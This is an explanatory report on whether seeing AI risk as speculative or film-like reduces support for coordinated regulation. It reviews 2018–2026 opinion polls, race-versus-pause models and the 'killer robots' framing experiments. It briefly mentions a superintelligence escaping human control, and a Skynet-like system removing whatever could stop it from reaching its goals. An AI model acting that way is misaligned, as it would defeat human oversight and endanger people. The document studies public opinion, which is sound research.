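# Whether seeing AI risk as speculative weakens support for coordinated regulation, and what alarm does instead

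## The three questions and what counts as a speculative risk

Long before legislators took up artificial intelligence (AI), films had shown several generations machines that turn on people, such as HAL 9000 and those in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Since 2023 leading researchers and company heads have issued warnings that sound similar. In May of that year hundreds of them, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Critics answer that such dangers are science fiction. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) restated the objection in September 2026, during a new round of industry warnings.

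People disagree about whether the danger from AI is real. They also have a political dispute about how the danger's resemblance to a film plot, and the alarm about it, affect the chances of regulating AI. This second dispute involves three causal claims.

### The three claims

One claim is that public support for regulation grows more slowly when AI risk seems unreal. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want stronger rules, make this case most fully in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise anyone because no one has experienced anything like a machine takeover, and films lead audiences to group it with superhero villains. Dupont (2023), in *AI Safety Paper*, disputes the premise that the public sees the risk as unreal. In polling of the British public, 65% thought an AI much more intelligent than a human was possible, while 17% thought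 the same of a time machine. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* instead lists science fiction among the things that drive public concern about AI.

A different claim is that alarm speeds up international cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that states will find it in their own interest to halt the most dangerous development once they think losing control would be bad enough. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also fear a loss of control, but they say the belief that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world pushes countries to race rather than cooperate. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, adds that talk of a new Cold War makes joint safety rules look naive.

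These positions are closer than they seem. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two rival states each choose to race or to pause. Each weighs the advantage of winning against the harm that an uncontrolled system would do to both. If both governments expect enough harm, both pause. If they expect somewhat less, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. But the greater the winner's advantage, the more harm they must expect before pausing becomes the better choice. Persuading governments that the technology is both deadly and decisive therefore gives them reasons both to pause and to race, and the claim about cooperation depends on which belief influences them more. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on an online forum, draws on a thesis by the international-relations scholar Nathan Sears to make the related point that when governments treat a danger to all humanity as a matter of national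 security, their actions often make it worse.

The remaining claim is that heightened fear of AI could strengthen authoritarian government, because a state that invokes human survival can ask for powers it would otherwise not get. Security scholars have raised this worry more generally. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, wanted security policy to centre on humanity's survival. *Existential security* (2023), a response to Sears, asks whether such a programme safeguards humanity or globalises power. Lind (2026) raises a milder, related worry in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, objecting to rushed rules and arguing that existing law, with modifications, is enough.

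### Superintelligence, existential risk and coordinated regulation

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. It differs from artificial general intelligence, which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The distinction matters when people answer questions about "AI" because one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a superintelligence.

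An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sears used a broader definition, which includes anything that could cause at least the collapse of civilisation. A collapse from which people later recovered would count only under Sears's definition.

Coordinated regulation means rules on AI that several actors accept together, above all agreements between states. A national licensing law is not coordinated in this sense, and a person can reasonably want one kind of regulation without the other. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly backs it. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected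 that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage, an objection that is much weaker against a rule China also follows.

### Three senses of "speculative"

People call a risk speculative for three reasons that are easy to confuse: nothing like it has ever happened, nobody can say how likely it is, or it reminds them of fiction. All three apply to superintelligence escaping human control. It has no precedent, it is a familiar film plot, and experts disagree widely about its likelihood. New Humanist reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI doom less likely than an asteroid strike, whereas Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes at least a one-in-ten chance.

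An asteroid strike, the risk in LeCun's comparison, is the best example of a risk that is speculative in only one sense. It is a stock plot of disaster films, but it has plenty of precedent, and astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. For years the connection with films was enough to make people laugh at the subject. In *Planetary Defense*, France (2000), an American air force officer, described raised eyebrows at both cocktail parties and congressional budget hearings. *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003) reports that an official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development considered this "giggle factor" the biggest barrier the field faced.

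The giggling about asteroids faded after people saw real events. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* dates the change in official attention from July 1994, when fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy hit Jupiter in view of amateur telescopes. Interest rose again in February 2013, after an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured 1,600 people. Attention grew even though the films had not gone away. If asteroids are any guide, people can take a film-like danger seriously once they have seen something like it happen, but that is too late to prevent the first case.

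A risk can also be unprecedented but understood well enough to calculate. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. No past event could settle the question, but the laws of nuclear reactions were well understood, so they calculated the answer and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, contrasts this episode with AI, where no such calculation is available.

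The distinction also bears on what a government should do. In CSER's lecture summary *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is that we can't learn from experience, and that uncertainty about the odds is a weaker reason.

### Four meanings of public support

"Public support" for regulating AI can mean that people approve of a rule when asked, rank the issue high among their concerns (its salience), take action such as writing to a representative or changing their vote, or would accept a cost for regulation, such as higher prices or slower growth.

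Approval is the easiest kind of support to give. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Most also called economic growth highly important. Respondents could rate both as important, so it is unclear from their answers how much growth anyone would give up for control.

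The four do not move together. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes to protecting satellites from cyberattack with seven sliders that covered the importance of the issue, spending on it and willingness to oppose cuts. A statistical model with three separate attitudes fitted the answers far better than a model with a single attitude, support (0.973 against 0.775 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit). Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in five countries rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although research broadly shows that the public favours strong rules for it. Similarly, an earlier American poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found far more support than opposition for curbs on AI, but little sign that AI stood out among the threats on people's minds. *Understanding support for AI regulation*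 (2025) suggests that the two differ because awareness of AI depends on how much information people take in, while support for regulating it depends more on trust, perceived risk and whether they think current rules go far enough.

A sense of unreality could therefore make a risk less salient without reducing approval for action against it. Asteroids are again an example. Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi* reports a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 60% of Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, more than for any other task on the list. Congress had already required NASA to search for the largest asteroids in 1998 and for smaller ones in 2005, and the annual budget for the work grew from a few million dollars to about 150 million. Even so, the subject remains "deep in the background". Breaking Defense (2013) blamed the mixing of fact and fiction for attention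 that rose whenever an asteroid came close and then faded. A cheap programme with high approval and a few committed backers got its money despite this low salience. Rules that cost powerful companies a great deal might need more public attention and more committed backers.

This somewhat reduces the disagreement over the claim about unreality. Dupont and Trippenbach and colleagues can both be right, because Dupont measured whether people believe superintelligence is possible and whether they approve of acting on the risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues are concerned with salience and action.

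### Availability and psychological distance

Two ideas from psychology explain why unreality might matter at all.

The availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their tests, people guessed that certain letters occur more often at the start of English words than in third place. The reverse is true, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter. The usual inference for AI is that a catastrophe nobody has lived through will seem unlikely. Wiener calls this the "unavailability heuristic". Trippenbach and colleagues see the opposite effect in internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots.

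But the heuristic can also work with fictional examples. When a reporter asked a Minnesota truck driver about the AP-NORC findings, he brought up *The Terminator* and added, "People relate to that." A vivid film may make a machine revolt seem more likely because it is easy to picture, or it may lead people to dismiss the whole idea as entertainment. Both effects are consistent with the theory, and only evidence can show which is larger.

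Psychological distance is the sense that an event is remote in time, space or likelihood, or that it would happen to other sorts of people. Distant events stay abstract, and abstract events are thought to move people less. Superintelligence seems distant in nearly all these ways. The natural remedy is to make it feel closer, and Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this on two other subjects, science funding (1,007 participants) and satellite cybersecurity (894). Some participants wrote a story about their own lives after a funding cut or a cyberattack, with an AI system that suggested details based on their circumstances. Others read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

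The personal story made the issue feel closer than the expert's story did, by almost the same amount in both studies (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread). Attitudes to policy rose less evenly, by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding, where the difference from unrelated writing was too small to distinguish from chance.

Research on climate change gives further reason for caution. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews evidence that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead to more action. Distance may instead change what people base their judgements on. In the two experiments in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, participants who thought about climate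 change as distant relied more on their scepticism, while those who thought about it as near relied more on their fear. If the same is true of AI risk, making it feel closer would increase support for regulation most among people who are already afraid.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

All three claims are about causes, and the available evidence differs in how much it can prove about them.

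A poll shows how many people hold a view and which views go together. Suppose a poll found that people who call AI takeover "science fiction" are less keen on regulation. The label might have put them off, they might have already disliked regulation and used the label to dismiss the case for it, or their trust in technology companies might have produced both answers. The poll would show the same correlation in each case. Asking the same people twice only partly solves this problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard and found that the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. The talk probably caused the rise, but the audience was already interested enough to attend, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether they were responding to the arguments, the occasion,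 or a wish to please the hosts.

A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning people at random to read different texts. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the texts. That is why Ashkinaze and colleagues can say that their system changed attitudes to satellite security. They are less able to say that it did so by making the issue feel close. They acknowledge that they randomised the writing task and not the feeling, so some other factor might have raised both closeness and support. Most arguments about science fiction and AI policy are also about how a message works, which is harder to establish than whether it works. These experiments also usually record what people say a few minutes after reading a few paragraphs, so the results may not carry over to the effects of decades of films,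 or to votes and treaties.

Historical cases show governments signing or refusing to sign agreements when the decision had real consequences, but they can't show what those governments would have done without the alarm. The comet of 1994 came before the congressional mandate of 1998, which fits the idea that a visible disaster prompts action. However, Congress had already asked NASA for a study of the impact hazard, which NASA completed in 1992, so some of the work was under way before the comet. Letters, minutes and memoirs can show what officials had in mind when they decided, and several cases that point the same way are stronger evidence than one. But few technologies have ever seemed to threaten everyone, so there will never be many cases to compare.

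## What opinion polls show about belief in AI risk and support for regulation

### The polls of autumn 2026

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, and even more want rules for the companies that build it. Several organisations asked about both in September and October 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September and asked how large the risk was. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity,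 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Many of these people are thinking of human misuse of AI rather than a machine uprising. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

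Regulation was even more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Reuters's *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describes another Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, in which most voters wanted new regulations and said the Trump administration and Congress did not take the risks seriously enough.

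Support for halting AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. When Public First offered two options, 48% said AI is already "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% said development should continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some of Public First's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

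Opinion differs by party, though less than on most American issues. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap in support for a pause was a little wider, at 58% to 44%.

### How far the wording drives the answers

The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll is high partly because the question was easy to say yes to. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can honestly be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and only 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The autumn warnings may explain some of the difference between the two polls, but probably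 not most of it.

Even similar questions can give very different results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, 53% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to Android Central. That is about twice the share in The Argument's poll eight months later. In the YouGov poll, 63% also thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, while 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have said both, so some people were probably agreeing with whatever statement they read.

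Far fewer people say AI is likely to wipe out humanity when the question sets a time limit. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought this at least somewhat likely, with no time limit given. That same month, Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults and estimated that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. The level of concern also depends on what the question asks. YouGov found that 46% were concerned about extinction from AI, whereas Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives and found that 72% worried little or not at all.

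Some of the concern in these polls comes from the question itself, because naming a threat can raise concern about it. YouGov's 2023 poll asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic and climate change. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. Before the poll had named any cause, only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, compared with 46% who were concerned about extinction by AI. The general figure should be at least as high, since extinction by AI is one kind of extinction. YouGov attributed the difference to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general statement that includes it.

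A poll question can also give people the story they respond to. In a British survey reported in IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, interviewers reminded people of films in which intelligent robots kill humans, then asked how far away the technology was. Sixty-two percent called such a future likely or very likely.

General attitudes to AI vary just as much from pollster to pollster. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 26% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46% unfavourably in an NBC News survey of 1,000 people in late February and early March 2026. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that 56% were favourable and 36% unfavourable in a HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters in July. A larger share gave neither answer in the NBC survey, but that can't explain the change from a clearly negative balance to a clearly positive one.

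Answers about policy change less with the wording of the question, at least where pollsters have tested this. In 2023, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% for a bare question, 61% when the question mentioned the fears of more than 1,000 technology leaders, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With only about 330 people in each group, differences this small could be due to chance. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral text and found lower support, with 51% in favour and 25% against.

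### Support for regulation before the alarm

Support for regulation was high in the earliest American polling, when few people expected a catastrophe, which suggests that seeing the risk as unreal did not hold support back. Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI. 82% agreed that AI or robots "require careful management", and 6% disagreed. The survey also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. Only 12% expected these to be "extremely bad" for humanity, with extinction a possible result, and another 22% expected them to be bad on balance.

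The median respondent in that survey gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028.

Zhang and Dafoe took their question about careful management from a 2017 European Union survey, in which 88% agreed and 7% disagreed. Americans agreed slightly less often, partly because more of them answered "don't know". The comparison covers only two rich, Western regions and leaves out China, without which an agreement on superintelligence would achieve little.

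Support for "careful management" is weak evidence of support for regulation, because the phrase is hard to oppose and does not mention government. Later polls asked about regulation directly. Rethink Priorities cites a poll by Harris and the research organisation MITRE in which 82% of Americans supported government regulation of AI in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its own poll in April 2023 found 70% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, and 62% wanted laws and regulations to guide its use.

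The American surveys that asked about both belief and policy compare as follows.

| Date | Survey | Belief in catastrophe | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe | 12% expect highly capable machines to be "extremely bad" | 82% want AI or robots carefully managed |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 9% think extinction at least moderately likely within ten years | 70% want an agency like the FDA |
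| April 2023 | YouGov | 46% concerned about extinction | 57–61% support a six-month pause |
| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | 63% see at least a moderate risk | 48% want development to pause |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% concerned about human survival | 86% want independent safety standards |

The questions differ too much for the rows to show a trend, but between 2018 and 2023 several times as many people wanted oversight as expected a disaster. It is therefore hard to defend the claim that public support is held back because the risk seems unreal, if support means approval of regulation in general, since approval was already so high that it had little room to grow. The claim is more plausible for drastic measures. A pause has never been as popular as safety standards, and some people may reject it because they don't think the danger is great enough to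 justify it.

One older British series fits the claim better. YouGov has asked Britons several times to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and YouGov (2023) reports that just 5% chose robots or AI in 2016. Only 27% then wanted the government to prepare for such threats. People often want plans even for threats they think unlikely. In YouGov's 2022 survey, 72% wanted preparations for the bees dying out, although only 16% thought this a likely cause of extinction, and 57% wanted plans for asteroid strikes. By comparison, the 27% figure suggests that Britons in 2016 did not take dangerous AI seriously.

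That reluctance faded before the extinction warnings of 2023. YouGov's 2022 survey showed that demand for government plans on AI had changed more since 2016 than demand for plans on any other threat. The share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction jumped only in 2023, when it rose ten points to about 17% (Rethink Priorities, 2024), compared with 55% for nuclear war. Support for government preparation therefore grew before most Britons had heard the heads of AI companies talk about extinction.

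American concern has risen since, though not steadily. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has the longest series of answers to one question. The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people. Fear of extinction, as measured by YouGov's question, fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

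Much of the recent rise in concern about AI came before the warnings of autumn 2026. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac found 53% in September. Caution was also popular before the warnings. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News they preferred careful development to a rush to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that safe development mattered more than keeping a lead.

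### Whether people who see more risk want more regulation

Poll totals don't show whether the people who fear AI most are also the ones who most want it regulated. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) looked for this link using a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 American adults answered between May and July 2023.

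They measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They also measured support for slowing AI down and for bans, including bans on AI smarter than humans and on data centres large enough to train it. Among people alike in trust, age, income, politics and other characteristics, those one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were on average 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher in support for bans. These are large differences for opinion research, and perceived risk predicted both kinds of support better than any measure of trust did.

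This does not mean that support depends on expecting extinction. The average answer to the extinction statement was 3.86, slightly towards disagreement, while the average for government regulation that slows AI was 4.90, towards agreement. The measure of risk also mixes extinction with ordinary harms, so a person could score high by worrying only about jobs or fraud. In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities found that people who expected extinction within fifty years were more likely to support a pause, but it found no robust link between expecting extinction in that period and supporting an agency like the FDA. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose both the pause and the agency.

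The AIMS results on trust show how a correlation can mislead. Americans who trusted government more were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). But they also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people who trust those want fewer restrictions. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with equal trust in companies and AI, those who trusted government more were slightly more supportive of slowing AI. They could make this correction because they had asked about all three kinds of trust. An attitude they did not ask about, such as a general dislike of new technology, could distort the figure for perceived risk in the same way.

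Support for regulation could also increase belief in AI risk. For example, a graphic designer who wants AI banned because it threatens her income has a reason to agree with every statement that calls it dangerous. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causation with these data and call for experiments.

Comparing two polls gives some reason to doubt that fear by itself produces support for regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about an agency like the FDA for AI, and Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April. In the Monmouth poll, 41% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 31% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Yet only 55% of Monmouth's respondents supported the agency, compared with 70% in the later poll. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for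 themselves".

The effect of familiarity with AI is similarly hard to determine. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using AI may make its dangers seem more real. But adults under 30 were also twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned, and if they use AI more, age could explain much of the difference between users and non-users. In the AIMS data, people who came across AI more often were less inclined to support slowing it down.

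### Approval without priority

Support is much weaker when people have to weigh AI against other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI ranked low in a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk, which questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Yet only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and in various polls around 60% were concerned about losing control of it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and officials decide issues that voters care little about, and that in the United States this favours the technology companies. As campaigners, they have an interest in showing that warnings of extinction have failed, but others have found the same gap.

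In Jain's figures from June 2026, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, while about 2% thought extinction likely and did. Roughly one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction therefore named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes these numbers imprecise, but they suggest that believing extinction is likely hardly changes which issues people care about most.

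Persuading more people that extinction is likely might therefore not raise AI's priority much, which counts against the view that disbelief keeps it off the political agenda. The finding fits better with the idea that people can believe in a danger and still find it remote. The Argument's question set no deadline, and a voter may expect AI to end humanity in some later century while worrying about this month's rent. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

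Public attention to AI may have grown since June. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Fortune reported in October that the data centres that run AI had become prominent in major midterm races. Neither fact shows how voters would now rank AI against other issues, and people angry about a nearby data centre may not be thinking about extinction.

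## Studies of whether science fiction changes attitudes to AI policy

Polls can't show whether films have led people to ridicule the danger from AI, which would weaken support for regulation, or to fear it more than the facts justify. People who argue about AI policy make both claims.

### Ridicule, fear and fictional evidence

On a podcast in March 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture hateful robots with guns and a time traveller will find the subject ridiculous. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes these remarks and replies that campaigners make things worse by denying that AI risk resembles such stories. In *The Terminator*, the military computer system Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat. Researchers similarly fear a system that removes whatever could stop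 it from reaching its goals. Someone who hears that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hears that machines might exterminate humanity, may suspect the speaker of hiding something.

skluug also thinks films can help a cause, as some people believe *The Day After* (1983) did for nuclear arms control. The example in the essay is asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out at about the time that asteroid tracking won political support. But the comet of 1994 had already hit Jupiter by then, so the films may have had little to do with it.

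People who study weapons commonly worry that science fiction makes the public too afraid of AI. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who wonders whether anyone would fear lethal autonomous machines if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films. Some American legal scholars use this worry to argue against strict rules. They say that decades of stories about murderous computers have encouraged audiences to view AI negatively, and that lawmakers should correct for this before adopting a pause, a moratorium or a licensing agency. They add that a moratorium might be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and that licensing could stifle innovation. But lawmakers can't correct for a distortion without knowing roughly how large it is, and a fear that began with a film may still be justified.

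Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, objects to films for a different reason, which he calls generalising from fictional evidence. Viewers treat *The Terminator* more like a historical case than a prophecy, and ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as if the war had happened. A story is a poor guide to the future because a storyteller has to choose one course of events, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. A scenario with ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the work of deciding which scenarios deserve attention.

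Films also favour scenarios that are fun to watch, such as a long war that humans might win, so they rarely show humanity dying suddenly. If Yudkowsky is right, a viewer could be too afraid of robot soldiers and not afraid enough of software, and a poll that measures only how worried people are wouldn't show this.

### The "killer robots" experiments

The best-known experiment on fiction and policy concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", a label critics have described as a scare tactic. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the label in May 2013 in a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults.

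Carpenter described the test on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Half the respondents read a question in dry military language about letting weapons choose their targets, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". A second question, about a campaign to ban such weapons, used either the term "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to the answers. A majority opposed the weapons, and a majority supported the campaign. Nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed the weapons.

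However, the survey might not have detected an effect if the label moved opinion by only four or five percentage points. Its margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole sample, which means roughly seven points for a comparison between two halves.

Kevin Young and Carpenter then studied films as well as labels. They published the results in 2018 and summarised them for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and television series they had seen, including several about killer robots. A random half answered this before the questions about weapons, and the rest answered it afterwards. The group that saw the list first should have opposed the weapons more if thinking about such films frightens people, or less if it makes the subject seem silly. Young and Carpenter found no significant difference between the groups, and again found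 no effect of the "killer robots" label.

In the study, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people. The difference was larger when the list of films came first. Both patterns appeared only among the most avid viewers.

Only part of this result comes from an experiment. Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions, so they can say that a reminder of films increased opposition among avid viewers. They could not randomise how many films people had watched. People who distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines go wrong, or people who follow technology closely may watch more science fiction and know more about the problems with autonomous weapons. In either case, avid viewers would be more opposed even if the films had not changed their views. The evidence for the effect of reminders is stronger, but it comes from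 a small group.

The lack of an effect on everyone else also has more than one possible explanation. A reminder might frighten some people and amuse others, and the two effects could cancel out. Or nearly all Americans may already be so familiar with the idea of killer robots that one more mention adds nothing. Researchers can't test Scharre's question directly, because it was about a world without the *Terminator* films and they have no comparison group of Americans from such a world.

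Young and Carpenter prefer a simpler explanation, that people fear fully autonomous weapons for good reasons. When they asked respondents to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. People don't always know where a fear came from, so this is weak evidence about causes. But Carpenter (2013) also reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. A sample of 1,000 contains few serving soldiers, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, films are unlikely to have frightened soldiers more than civilians, so they probably don't explain the difference.

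### Science fiction inside the campaign for a ban

Fiction could affect policy through activists and officials even if it didn't change public attitudes. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and attended key events of the campaign against autonomous weapons. Campaigners said they had chosen the "killer robots" label mainly to interest journalists, which seems to have worked. They also used particular films. In 2014, for example, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

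The label did give opponents something to attack. When the campaign began in 2013, the lawyer Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch, one of its leading members, of using scare tactics to simplify a complex subject. A reader of Carpenter's blog worried instead that comic-book language would let opponents belittle the issue. Carpenter replied that the survey was partly meant to test both possibilities and that the label had little effect either way.

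A public survey can't show whether the label "killer robots" made campaigners less credible to diplomats. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in May 2014, about a year after the campaign began, so the label didn't keep the subject out of diplomacy. But nobody can say whether governments would have met sooner, or taken the matter more seriously, if the campaign had chosen a less dramatic name.

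According to Good Authority, Daniel Furman and Paul Musgrave found signs that Tom Clancy's thrillers shaped important parts of American foreign policy under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. If a few officials get their picture of AI from films, that could matter more than a small change in public opinion.

### Carpenter and Horowitz on public opposition

Researchers disagree about how firmly the public opposes autonomous weapons, even when fiction isn't mentioned. Public opinion matters legally because the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war, refers to "the dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch cited the clause in calling for a ban, and Carpenter's 2013 survey seemed to show that the public did oppose these weapons.

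Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios. Among people who read no scenario, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among people who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

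Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that the scenarios were one-sided. In the 2013 survey, people had said in their own words that they feared civilian deaths, malfunctions and more frequent wars, but Horowitz tested no scenario that included any of these. Carpenter also argued that conscience means what people think is right, so an experiment that tells people a weapon is necessary and effective measures how easily they will set their conscience aside.

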